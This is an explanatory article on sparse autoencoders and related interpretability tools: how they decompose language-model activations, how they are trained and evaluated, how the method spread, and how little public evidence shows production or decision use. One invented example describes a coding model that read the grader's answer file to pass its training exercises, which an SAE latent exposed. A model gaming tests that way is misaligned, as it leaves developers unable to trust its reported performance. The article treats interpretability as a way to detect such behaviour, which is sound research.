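# Sparse autoencoders and interpretability tools: wide research uptake, little production use

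## What it means to read a model's internals, and to use the reading

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, into many parts that people can try to name. It is a tool of interpretability, the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a detailed demonstration on a very small language model in 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba's Qwen team, university groups and startups have since adopted the method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies in language processing alone.

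Practical results have come more slowly. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe growing worry that much interpretability research has had no practical impact, which they attribute more to missing evaluation criteria than to missing methods. Whether the worry is fair depends on what these tools read and what should count as using the reading.

### Tokens, layers and activations

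A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the list for "it" can take in information about the noun that "it" stands for. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the numbers in the list instead of replacing them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the output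 of every earlier layer, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), a paper on changing model behaviour from the inside, writes the residual-stream activation of token *i* at layer *ℓ* as *h*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾, a vector of length *d*. Elhage and colleagues put *d* in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and a *d* of 1,600, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 48,000 residual-stream activations, or about 77 million numbers. Anyone who runs the model can record all of them, but they come without labels.

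### Why single neurons mislead

The obvious place to look for meaning is the single neuron, which in this literature is one entry in the middle of an MLP. There is some reason to expect neurons to mean something, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which makes those axes special. The residual stream has no special axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, together with the matrices that connect it to the layers, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single entry of a residual-stream activation to stand for anything.

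In practice, single neurons also make poor detectors, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If it were used to detect Korean, it would also flag academic citations.

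The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops in detail. It builds on the idea that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space. If features 1, 2 and so on have strengths *x*₁, *x*₂, …, the activation is *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. The best-known evidence for this comes from older work on word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Superposition is the further claim that a model can hold more features than its activations have dimensions, because the directions may overlap a little.

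A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with *n*. When one feature is active, others whose directions partly overlap with it look slightly active too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. A model can tolerate interference if its features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive most of the time, because two overlapping features will then rarely be active together. Features for Korean text or DNA sequences, for example, are inactive on most text.

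*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

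In the pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart. If every direction has length one, a feature at full strength produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the two opposite corners. The last step of the network turns negative numbers into zero, which removes the −0.81s. The 0.31s remain as noise unless the network filters them out.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes models as having far more features than neurons, with far fewer features active at any moment than there are neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are best suited to sharing space, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But a concept that matters to a safety team can easily be rare in the training data, so nothing guarantees it gets a clean direction. How much of this carries over to full-sized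 models is an open question, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear".

A neuron can also have several unrelated meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four kinds of input that never occur together, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron switches on for only one kind, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it switches on for two kinds, the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though no directions overlap.

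### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe checks an activation for one property that somebody chose beforehand. The researcher collects examples with and without the property, records the activation *h* for each, and fits a list of weights *w* and a number *b* so that

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 when the property is present and near 0 when it is not. Here *w*·*h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The blog Astral Codex Ten imagines a model with three neurons in which the activations for cats average out at [0.8, 0, 0.35]. A cat probe for that model might have *w* = [8, 0, 3.5] and *b* = −4. It would give the average cat activation a score of 0.97, and an activation of [0.1, 0.9, 0.2] a score of 0.08.

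*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes as a way to study what each layer of a network contributes. Researchers still often fit one probe per layer, as *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security holes in code, describes. A probe takes very little compute to run, but it depends heavily on the examples used to train it. If they all show cats as pets, the probe may miss the cats in a veterinary textbook. A high score shows only that the activation contains the information. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a useful predictor need not correspond to anything the model uses.

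The attraction of an SAE over a probe is that it can turn up something nobody had thought to look for, because it needs no labels and no property chosen in advance. It rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the few that are not. Each entry in the list is called a latent and has its own direction in activation space, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. People (or another language model) then name each latent by looking at the texts on which it is active and guessing what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's short summary of the work, mentions DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements among the results. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes what still has to be shown, since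 a latent is only a candidate for a feature and the guess about its meaning may be wrong.

Steering changes activations instead of reading them. In its simplest form, it replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *cv*, where *v* is a direction and *c* sets the strength. The model's parameters stay fixed (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). The direction may come from a probe, an SAE latent, or subtracting one set of activations from another. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". Their model continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, but with "you are so beautiful" when they added the difference. Adding a similar vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL made the model talk about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared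 with about 2% without it.

Researchers can also remove a direction, which they call ablation. *One Token Can Be Enough* treats this as the same addition with a coefficient that depends on the activation. These interventions have side effects. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, a Meta model, away from toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) also warns that steering can damage fluency or reasoning, and that some methods depend on picking the right layer and direction for each model.

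For reading a model's internals, steering is mostly useful as a check. If neither adding nor removing a supposed "deception" direction changes what the model does, the label looks doubtful. A successful edit supports the label less than it seems to, because it shows what the edit does. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for further evidence before anyone concludes that the unedited model works the same way.

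### Three levels of use

People who call an interpretability tool "useful" may mean very different things. Research uptake, the use of a method in papers, open releases and experiments, can be large while nothing outside the field changes. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and others in which most citations of interpretability papers were not for changes to training, architecture or evaluation.

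Production use means that a tool runs on live traffic or is a regular step in making or releasing a model. Decision use means a documented case in which a reading of a model's internals changed what a developer trained, fixed, released or withheld. Either can occur without the other. A probe may score every message for a year without altering the developer's plans for the model, and a developer may stop a release because of a single investigation whose code nobody runs again.

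The test for decision use requires a named reading, a named decision, and some sign that the decision would otherwise have been different. The third requirement is the hardest to meet, and it is similar to Orgad and colleagues' definition of an action as a human decision, made in response to an interpretability finding, "that would not have been taken otherwise". Their definition is broader because it includes decisions by clinicians, policymakers and ordinary users. They also place Anthropic's analysis of activations during a safety audit of Claude in their top category, for work that is both concrete and validated. That analysis alone would not pass the test for decision use, because we would also need to know what Anthropic did differently as a result.

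The following invented case would pass. A company approves a coding model for release in March after it passes every behavioural test. An engineer then notices that one latent, whose examples all concern leaked exam answers, is active in a fifth of the transcripts from the last stage of training. She reads them and finds that the model could read the grader's answer file. The company removes the faulty exercises, retrains the model and releases it in May. In its public report, the company gives the date of the original approval, the tests that missed the problem and the latent that led the engineer to the file. The reading and the decision can both be identified, and the earlier approval is good evidence that the company would have released the original model without the reading.

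A second invented company publishes ten pages on its model's latents. One latent, labeled "fictional scenario", is active during safety tests, and the company writes that interpretability informed its overall assessment. It then ships the model unchanged on the planned date. The company has read the model's internals, but no one can point to a decision based on that reading, and nothing suggests the company would have acted differently without it. The analysis fails the test even if it is excellent and reassured the people who signed off.

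Release gates are harder to classify. Suppose a company would hold back any model that fails a certain probe, but every model so far has passed, so the probe has not changed any release. Here, such a probe counts as production use only once it has blocked a model. This rule probably undercounts the influence of such tools, but a looser one would credit them with decisions that nobody outside the company can check.

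### Why public evidence misleads in both directions

Nearly everything outsiders know about production and decision use comes from developers, who choose what to disclose, so some real use must be invisible. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an academic study that scores AI companies on 100 indicators, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 and that post-deployment use is among the most opaque areas. Part of the fall reflects stricter indicators, but companies also cooperated less. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The index team had to prepare the initial reports for some companies itself, including Anthropic, the source of much of the public evidence on SAEs. Stanford HAI's *Transparency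 in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

The index covers transparency in general, not interpretability tools specifically, but it gives reason to treat a company's silence about these tools as weak evidence that it doesn't use them. A company that says nothing about probes on its live traffic may well be running some. Academic incentives also discourage reporting. Orgad and colleagues complain that reviewers may dismiss a practical application as "merely engineering", which gives the people who build one little reason to write it up.

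The opposite error arises because developers like to report that their research is useful. A success story helps the research team within the company and improves the company's public reputation for safety, while a tool that found nothing makes a poor announcement. Other areas of research show some signs of this filtering. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers, according to seven current and former scientists cited in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's own models did worse.

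Four anonymous sources made a related complaint to Wired, saying that OpenAI was reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. These are allegations, and the ones about OpenAI concern economics. They make a bias towards good news in interpretability plausible, but they don't show that it exists.

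At least one clear counterexample comes from Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he explained publicly why the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he pointed to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), where simple steering had proved more effective than complex methods. Nanda had every reason to promote the field's more ambitious work, so his admission deserves more weight than a general statement in a release report that interpretability was helpful.

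## How a sparse autoencoder is built and trained

Training an SAE takes billions of activations, and the settings that researchers choose affect what its latents end up standing for.

### Collecting activations

Researchers first choose a place in the model, most often the residual stream after one layer, and run a large amount of text through the model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they expected a layer near the end to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes a separate SAE for every layer of seven models.

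*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google DeepMind. The team ran passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and recorded an activation for every token except padding and the markers at the start and end of a text. They shuffled the activations in groups of about a million and rescaled them so that their average squared length was 1. Raw lengths can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude, so rescaling let the team reuse the same training settings more reliably. The Qwen team also discarded activations of extreme length, which often came from the first token of a text.

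Each SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 billion activations from one location take up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project used about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). Storing activations for 10 to 100 days was still typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once.

### Encoding, decoding and the loss

The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of latents *z*:

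*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*W*ₑ has one row of weights for each latent, and *b*ₑ adds one number to each. In the original design, *f* is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

*ĥ* = *b* + *Dz*

The columns of *D* are the directions in the dictionary, and *b* is a constant offset. Written out, the rebuilt activation is *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, which is the same kind of weighted sum that the superposition hypothesis describes. Training adjusts all these weights to lower the loss:

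‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*z*ᵢ|

The first term of the training loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second, the L1 penalty, sums the absolute values of all the latents, and *λ* sets its weight. Without a penalty, an SAE could rebuild each activation from thousands of latents at once, too many for a person to interpret.

To see what the penalty does, suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. Let *b* be zero and the activation *h* be (1.2, 1.6). The code (0, 0, 2) rebuilds *h* exactly, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). So does the code (1.2, 1.6, 0). The penalty is 2*λ* for the first code and 2.8*λ* for the second, so training favours the first.

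That answer is right if the model has a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and wrong if it has two separate features that happened to occur together, but the loss is the same in both cases.

Training can also lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the entries. If the third direction were (6, 8) instead, an entry of 0.2 would rebuild *h* just as well with a tenth of the penalty. Researchers usually prevent this by forcing every direction to have length one. Lieberum and colleagues reset the lengths after every update.

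A less obvious problem is shrinkage, where the penalty makes the latents too small even when the SAE has picked exactly the right one. If the third entry is *t* and the others are zero, the loss in the example is (2 − *t*)² + *λt*. With *λ* = 0.1, the loss is lowest at *t* = 1.95, where it is 0.1975, compared with 0.2 at the correct value of 2. With *λ* = 1, the minimum moves to *t* = 1.5.

### Picking latents without shrinking them

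The encoder must determine which latents are active and estimate how strong they are, and ReLU makes it hard to do both well. Suppose the rows of *W*ₑ are the same three directions as in the dictionary. For *h* = (1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes 1.2, 1.6 and 2 before applying ReLU. All three are positive, so every latent stays active and the rebuilt activation is (2.4, 3.2), twice as long as *h*. Subtracting 1.6 from each number before ReLU would turn off the first two latents but also reduce the third from 2 to 0.4.

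**TopK** keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. In the example, *k* = 1 gives (0, 0, 2), which is exactly right. Because *k* fixes the number of active latents, TopK needs no L1 penalty, and the main loss is the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage by freezing the choice of active latents in trained SAEs and finding the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths went up on average in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK ones. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, used TopK to avoid shrinkage, and the Qwen team used it with *k* set to 50 or 100.

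**Gated SAEs** solve the problem with two calculations in the encoder, one that determines whether each latent is active and another that estimates its strength. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) applied the L1 penalty only to the first calculation, so it does not reduce the strengths. A yes-or-no output provides no gradient for training, so they penalised the values used to compute it and added a second reconstruction loss to keep those values informative. Each training update takes 50% more compute. Gated SAEs gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity than ordinary SAEs, even those with dictionaries 50% larger. They needed about half as many active latents for comparable quality.

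**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. A threshold of 1.8 would again give (0, 0, 2) in the example. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaced the L1 penalty with *λ* times the number of active latents, a count known as L0. An active latent now adds the same penalty whether its value is 2 or 1.95, so the penalty does not shrink active values.

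A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents the same, so training again has no slope to follow. But across many activations, some values will lie close to the threshold. Raising it slightly turns those latents off, which lowers the penalty by *λ* each time but changes the reconstruction error. The method estimates this trade-off from values in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold rises if the average increase in error would be smaller than *λ*, and falls if it would be larger.

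**BatchTopK** addresses a weakness of TopK, which uses the same number of latents for every token, however much there is to describe. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch of activations instead of to each token. Suppose *k* = 1 and a batch contains two tokens, one with largest entries of 3.0 and 2.5 and the other with largest entries of 0.4 and 0.2. TopK keeps 3.0 and 0.4, while BatchTopK keeps 3.0 and 2.5 and uses no latents for the second token. In a trained SAE, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per token, and many of the lowest counts came from the marker at the start of a text.

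In use, the result for one token should not depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda therefore switched to a fixed threshold after training, set to the average of the smallest value kept in each batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same procedure.

None of these methods is clearly best. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B, and its developers call it "a mild improvement" over the usual methods. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but on Gemma 2 2B it did less damage to the model's predictions than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting. BatchTopK is easier to tune, because researchers can set the average number of active latents directly instead of trying different values of *λ*.

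**Matryoshka SAEs** address a different problem. In a large dictionary, the pressure to use few latents can break up general concepts. A latent for punctuation may give way to separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls. The loss adds up one reconstruction error for each size *m*:

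Σₘ ‖*h* − (*b* + *D*₁:ₘ*z*₁:ₘ)‖²

Here *D*₁:ₘ and *z*₁:ₘ are the first *m* directions and latents. If the sizes were 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first 1,000 latents would have to rebuild the activation by themselves, which favours general concepts. The last 12,000 appear only in the largest reconstruction and can specialise. Nesting makes the overall reconstruction slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents from one training run to the next.

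### Dead latents and training cost

Some latents stop activating during training and never activate again. A latent that is always zero contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so the ordinary loss provides no signal for changing it. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. They also cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

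Two fixes reduce the number of dead latents, the ones that have stopped activating. Each latent's encoder weights start equal to its decoder direction, and an additional loss trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. This loss usually has a weight of 1/32 and uses the 512 dead latents with the largest values before the cutoff. In OpenAI's largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, only 7% were dead, though that is still more than a million. JumpReLU SAEs also had few dead latents and didn't need the additional loss.

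Latents can also be active too often. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that more latents were active on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated SAEs, and that these latents tended to be harder to interpret. But in dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, fewer than 80 (less than 0.06%) were this active.

The width of the model and the expansion factor, which is the number of latents per dimension, determine the size of an SAE. If each activation has 4,096 numbers and the expansion factor is 8, the SAE has 32,768 latents. The encoder and decoder each have 4,096 × 32,768 weights, or about 134 million, for a total of about 268 million for one layer. *b*ₑ and *b* add fewer than 37,000 numbers.

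*Qwen-Scope* uses an expansion factor of 16 for Qwen3-8B, whose activations also have 4,096 numbers. One SAE therefore has about 537 million weights, and a set for all 36 layers has about 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model.

Training a single SAE is fairly quick once the activations are on disk. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations for a 131,000-latent SAE in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, 8 billion activations would take about a day. But training the full set of SAEs for *Gemma Scope* took more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

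Larger dictionaries also need more data. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly with the number of latents to the power 0.65. Doubling the number of latents would therefore take about 57% more tokens. If the compute per token also doubles, total training compute rises to about three times as much.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, while a transcoder takes the input to part of the model, usually an MLP, and predicts that part's output. The transcoder's loss compares its prediction, *b* + *Dz*, with the MLP's actual output. Its latents may therefore represent steps in a computation, whereas an SAE's latents describe the model's state at one point. Gemma Scope includes one set of transcoders, for the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B.

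A crosscoder combines activations from several layers into one shared list of latents, *z*, and reconstructs each layer's activations with a separate decoder. For layer *ℓ*, the reconstruction is *ĥ*⁽ˡ⁾ = *b*⁽ˡ⁾ + *D*⁽ˡ⁾*z*. If a feature persists through ten layers, ten separate SAEs may each have a latent for it, but a crosscoder can represent it with one. Researchers can also train a crosscoder on two versions of a model, such as before and after fine-tuning. A latent that matters for reconstructing only one version's activations may indicate what changed.

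### Labelling the latents

Training gives each latent a direction and an index number, such as 6159, but no description of what it represents. One way to interpret latents is to start with a concept, collect texts that have that property and texts that don't, and look for the latents whose average values differ most between the two sets. This method requires labelled examples, which training the autoencoder does not.

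The alternative is to start with a latent and have a language model explain it, since nobody could label millions of latents by hand. In *Jumping Ahead*, the researchers gave Google's Gemini Flash a list of passages with the latent's value on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. Gemini wrote an explanation, then used it to predict the value on each token without seeing the true values. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and true values.

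The researchers repeated this for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. They also scored an SAE with random weights. Its average score was much lower but clearly above zero, so a positive score alone isn't evidence that training found anything. Gemini made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, which makes the test easier than one on new text.

A label that is too broad can also get a good score. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" scored highly under an earlier automated method. Suppose a collection of text contained "stop" 1,000 times, including 100 times in those two phrases. The broad label would cover all 100 cases where the feature was active (perfect recall), but it would be right only 10% of the time (poor precision). A test that mostly uses passages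 where the feature is active would miss the 900 cases where the label was wrong.

Gao and colleagues found it too expensive to check precision properly with a model as large as GPT-4, so they used a cheaper method that describes latents as patterns of tokens. This method works only for simple patterns. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of examples that fit it. They want labels tested on new text, including near misses that should not activate the latent.

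Human ratings avoid some of these problems but cover far fewer latents. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had people rate 342 latents from Gated and ordinary SAEs, mostly without knowing which type each came from, and the two types received similar ratings. All the raters were authors of the paper or their colleagues, and they focused on the examples with the highest values. A latent can look clear in those examples and still respond to unrelated text at lower values. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a large share of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning well enough.

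### What the usual measures leave out

Researchers normally report reconstruction error relative to a baseline that always guesses the average activation, so a score of 0.1 means that 10% of the variance is missing. The score doesn't measure whether the missing part affects the model's behavior, and a perfect score doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no interesting structure, since it would just list every possible activation.

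L0, the average number of latents active per token, measures how short the description is. Researchers usually report it with reconstruction error, because allowing more active latents tends to improve the reconstruction. L0 does not measure whether the active latents represent clear concepts. Because it is an average, it can also hide large differences between tokens, or the presence of a few latents that are active nearly all the time.

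A more direct test replaces the activation with its reconstruction while the model is running, and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Some papers convert this into a percentage called loss recovered. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0, its loss with the activation set to zero is 12.0, and its loss with the SAE's reconstruction is 2.18. The SAE has recovered 98.2% of the difference between the first two losses.

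OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure, but setting a residual-stream activation to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues instead estimated how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place. It would need 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4, and I think this figure better shows how much the SAE missed.

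Any average over ordinary text also gives rare concepts very little weight. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens and the reconstruction raises the model's loss there by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. An SAE's quality also varies with the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues got better results on mathematics problems than on proceedings of the European Parliament.

They also tried SAEs trained on a base model on Google's chat-tuned version of that model. These SAEs harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on its own activations, but their reconstruction error was worse. One explanation they suggest is that what the SAEs fail to reconstruct may include chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. If so, a safety team that looked only at the spliced-in loss could overlook those features.

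Gao and colleagues added two more direct tests of the latents. They checked how well the best single latent could predict the answer in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. This test shows whether an SAE has found concepts that people expect, but it depends on choosing the right concepts. They also removed latents one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the model's possible next tokens. On their scale, removing a latent from GPT-2 Small affected 10–14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% for removing one entry of the residual stream.

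### Editing a latent without adding the SAE's errors

A researcher can test the effect of weakening one latent by encoding the activation, reducing the latent, decoding the result and letting the model continue. This also replaces the original activation with an imperfect reconstruction, so a change in behaviour might come from the reconstruction rather than the edit.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way around this. The part that the SAE fails to rebuild is *e* = *h* − (*b* + *Dz*). If *z*′ is the edited list of latents, adding *e* back gives

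*h*′ = *b* + *Dz*′ + *e* = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

In the earlier example, shrinkage produced the code (0, 0, 1.95), which rebuilds *h* = (1.2, 1.6) as (1.17, 1.56), leaving an error *e* of (0.03, 0.04). Replacing *h* with this reconstruction changes the activation even if the researcher edits nothing. With *e* added back, an unchanged code gives exactly (1.2, 1.6). Reducing the third latent from 1.95 to 1 then gives (0.63, 0.84), and the whole difference from *h* comes from the edit.

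When only one latent changes, this is the same as steering along its direction. In an example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. Latent 6159, which the team associated with Chinese, was highly active. Suppressing it kept the answer in English.

An edit can still be unreliable after the error is added back. Part of a concept may be in *e*, so setting the concept's latent to zero leaves that part in place. The edited activation may also be unlike anything the model normally produces. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing the edit with others of the same size, using replacement values that occur naturally, and checking for effects on unrelated behaviour. They also caution that changing a latent's value by the same amount in two dictionaries may not produce equally strong edits, since the scale depends on how each dictionary was trained.

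## How the method spread from Anthropic to OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's 2023 paper made SAEs well known, but other groups had already trained them on language models, and the mathematics is decades older.

### Precursors

Gao and colleagues trace the idea to signal processing. In 1993 Mallat and Zhang described signals as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Three years later Olshausen and Field showed how to learn such a dictionary from data. Of the later refinements, TopK comes from a 2013 paper, and JumpReLU shares its name with a 2019 defence against inputs designed to fool neural networks.

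Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave researchers a reason to try this on language models by listing dictionary learning as one of three ways to recover features hidden by superposition. A few months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety startup Conjecture, tested the simplest version. Their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), began with artificial activations because nobody knows the true features of a real model.

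The researchers invented twice as many directions as the space had dimensions and mixed a few at a time. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. The researchers then trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on the mixtures. For each invented direction, they took the cosine similarity of the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) and averaged the results. If three invented directions had best matches of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.50, the score would be 0.82.

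The SAE recovered nearly all the true directions. This slightly surprised the researchers, because a dictionary can reconstruct data well without matching the directions that produced it. The method worked for penalties that varied almost tenfold and for dictionaries from one to eight times the correct size. The results on a real six-layer language model that the team had trained on Wikipedia looked different enough that the team wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions.

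They published anyway so that others could start work. The code was proprietary, but several people rebuilt the artificial-data experiment from the description. One was Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, who had also commented on the report and was later first author on *Towards Monosemanticity*.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart, Sharkey and colleagues reported clearer results on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Sharkey's co-authors worked with groups such as EleutherAI, a research nonprofit, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

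They scored the latents by how well automatic labels predicted their activations, a method OpenAI had published for neurons. The first five latents in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the highest-scoring one was active on the number 5. On average, SAE latents scored higher than single entries of the activation, random directions and two older ways of splitting data into components. The advantage was large in early layers but almost disappeared in the last layer.

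A second experiment used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The researchers replaced one name, recorded the latents for the new sentence and copied their values into a run on the original. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components, an older method, to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the new sentence. The latents therefore had some measurable connection to the model's behavior, and anyone could check this with the public code.

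### Anthropic moves from 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October 2023, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged both earlier projects. They studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons, which they describe as roughly the simplest language model they could not explain. They recorded 8 billion activations and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

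Before choosing SAEs, Anthropic's researchers tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still had several unrelated meanings. They also tried more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, but chose SAEs because they handled large datasets more easily and because a stronger algorithm might have extracted features that the language model could not use.

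The paper was much more detailed than its predecessors, with browsable pages for the latents of 90 dictionaries and an appendix of advice on training new ones. Researchers still did not know whether the method would work on a commercial model.

Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, on 21 May 2024. They trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, using the same version that customers had at the time. The autoencoders had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

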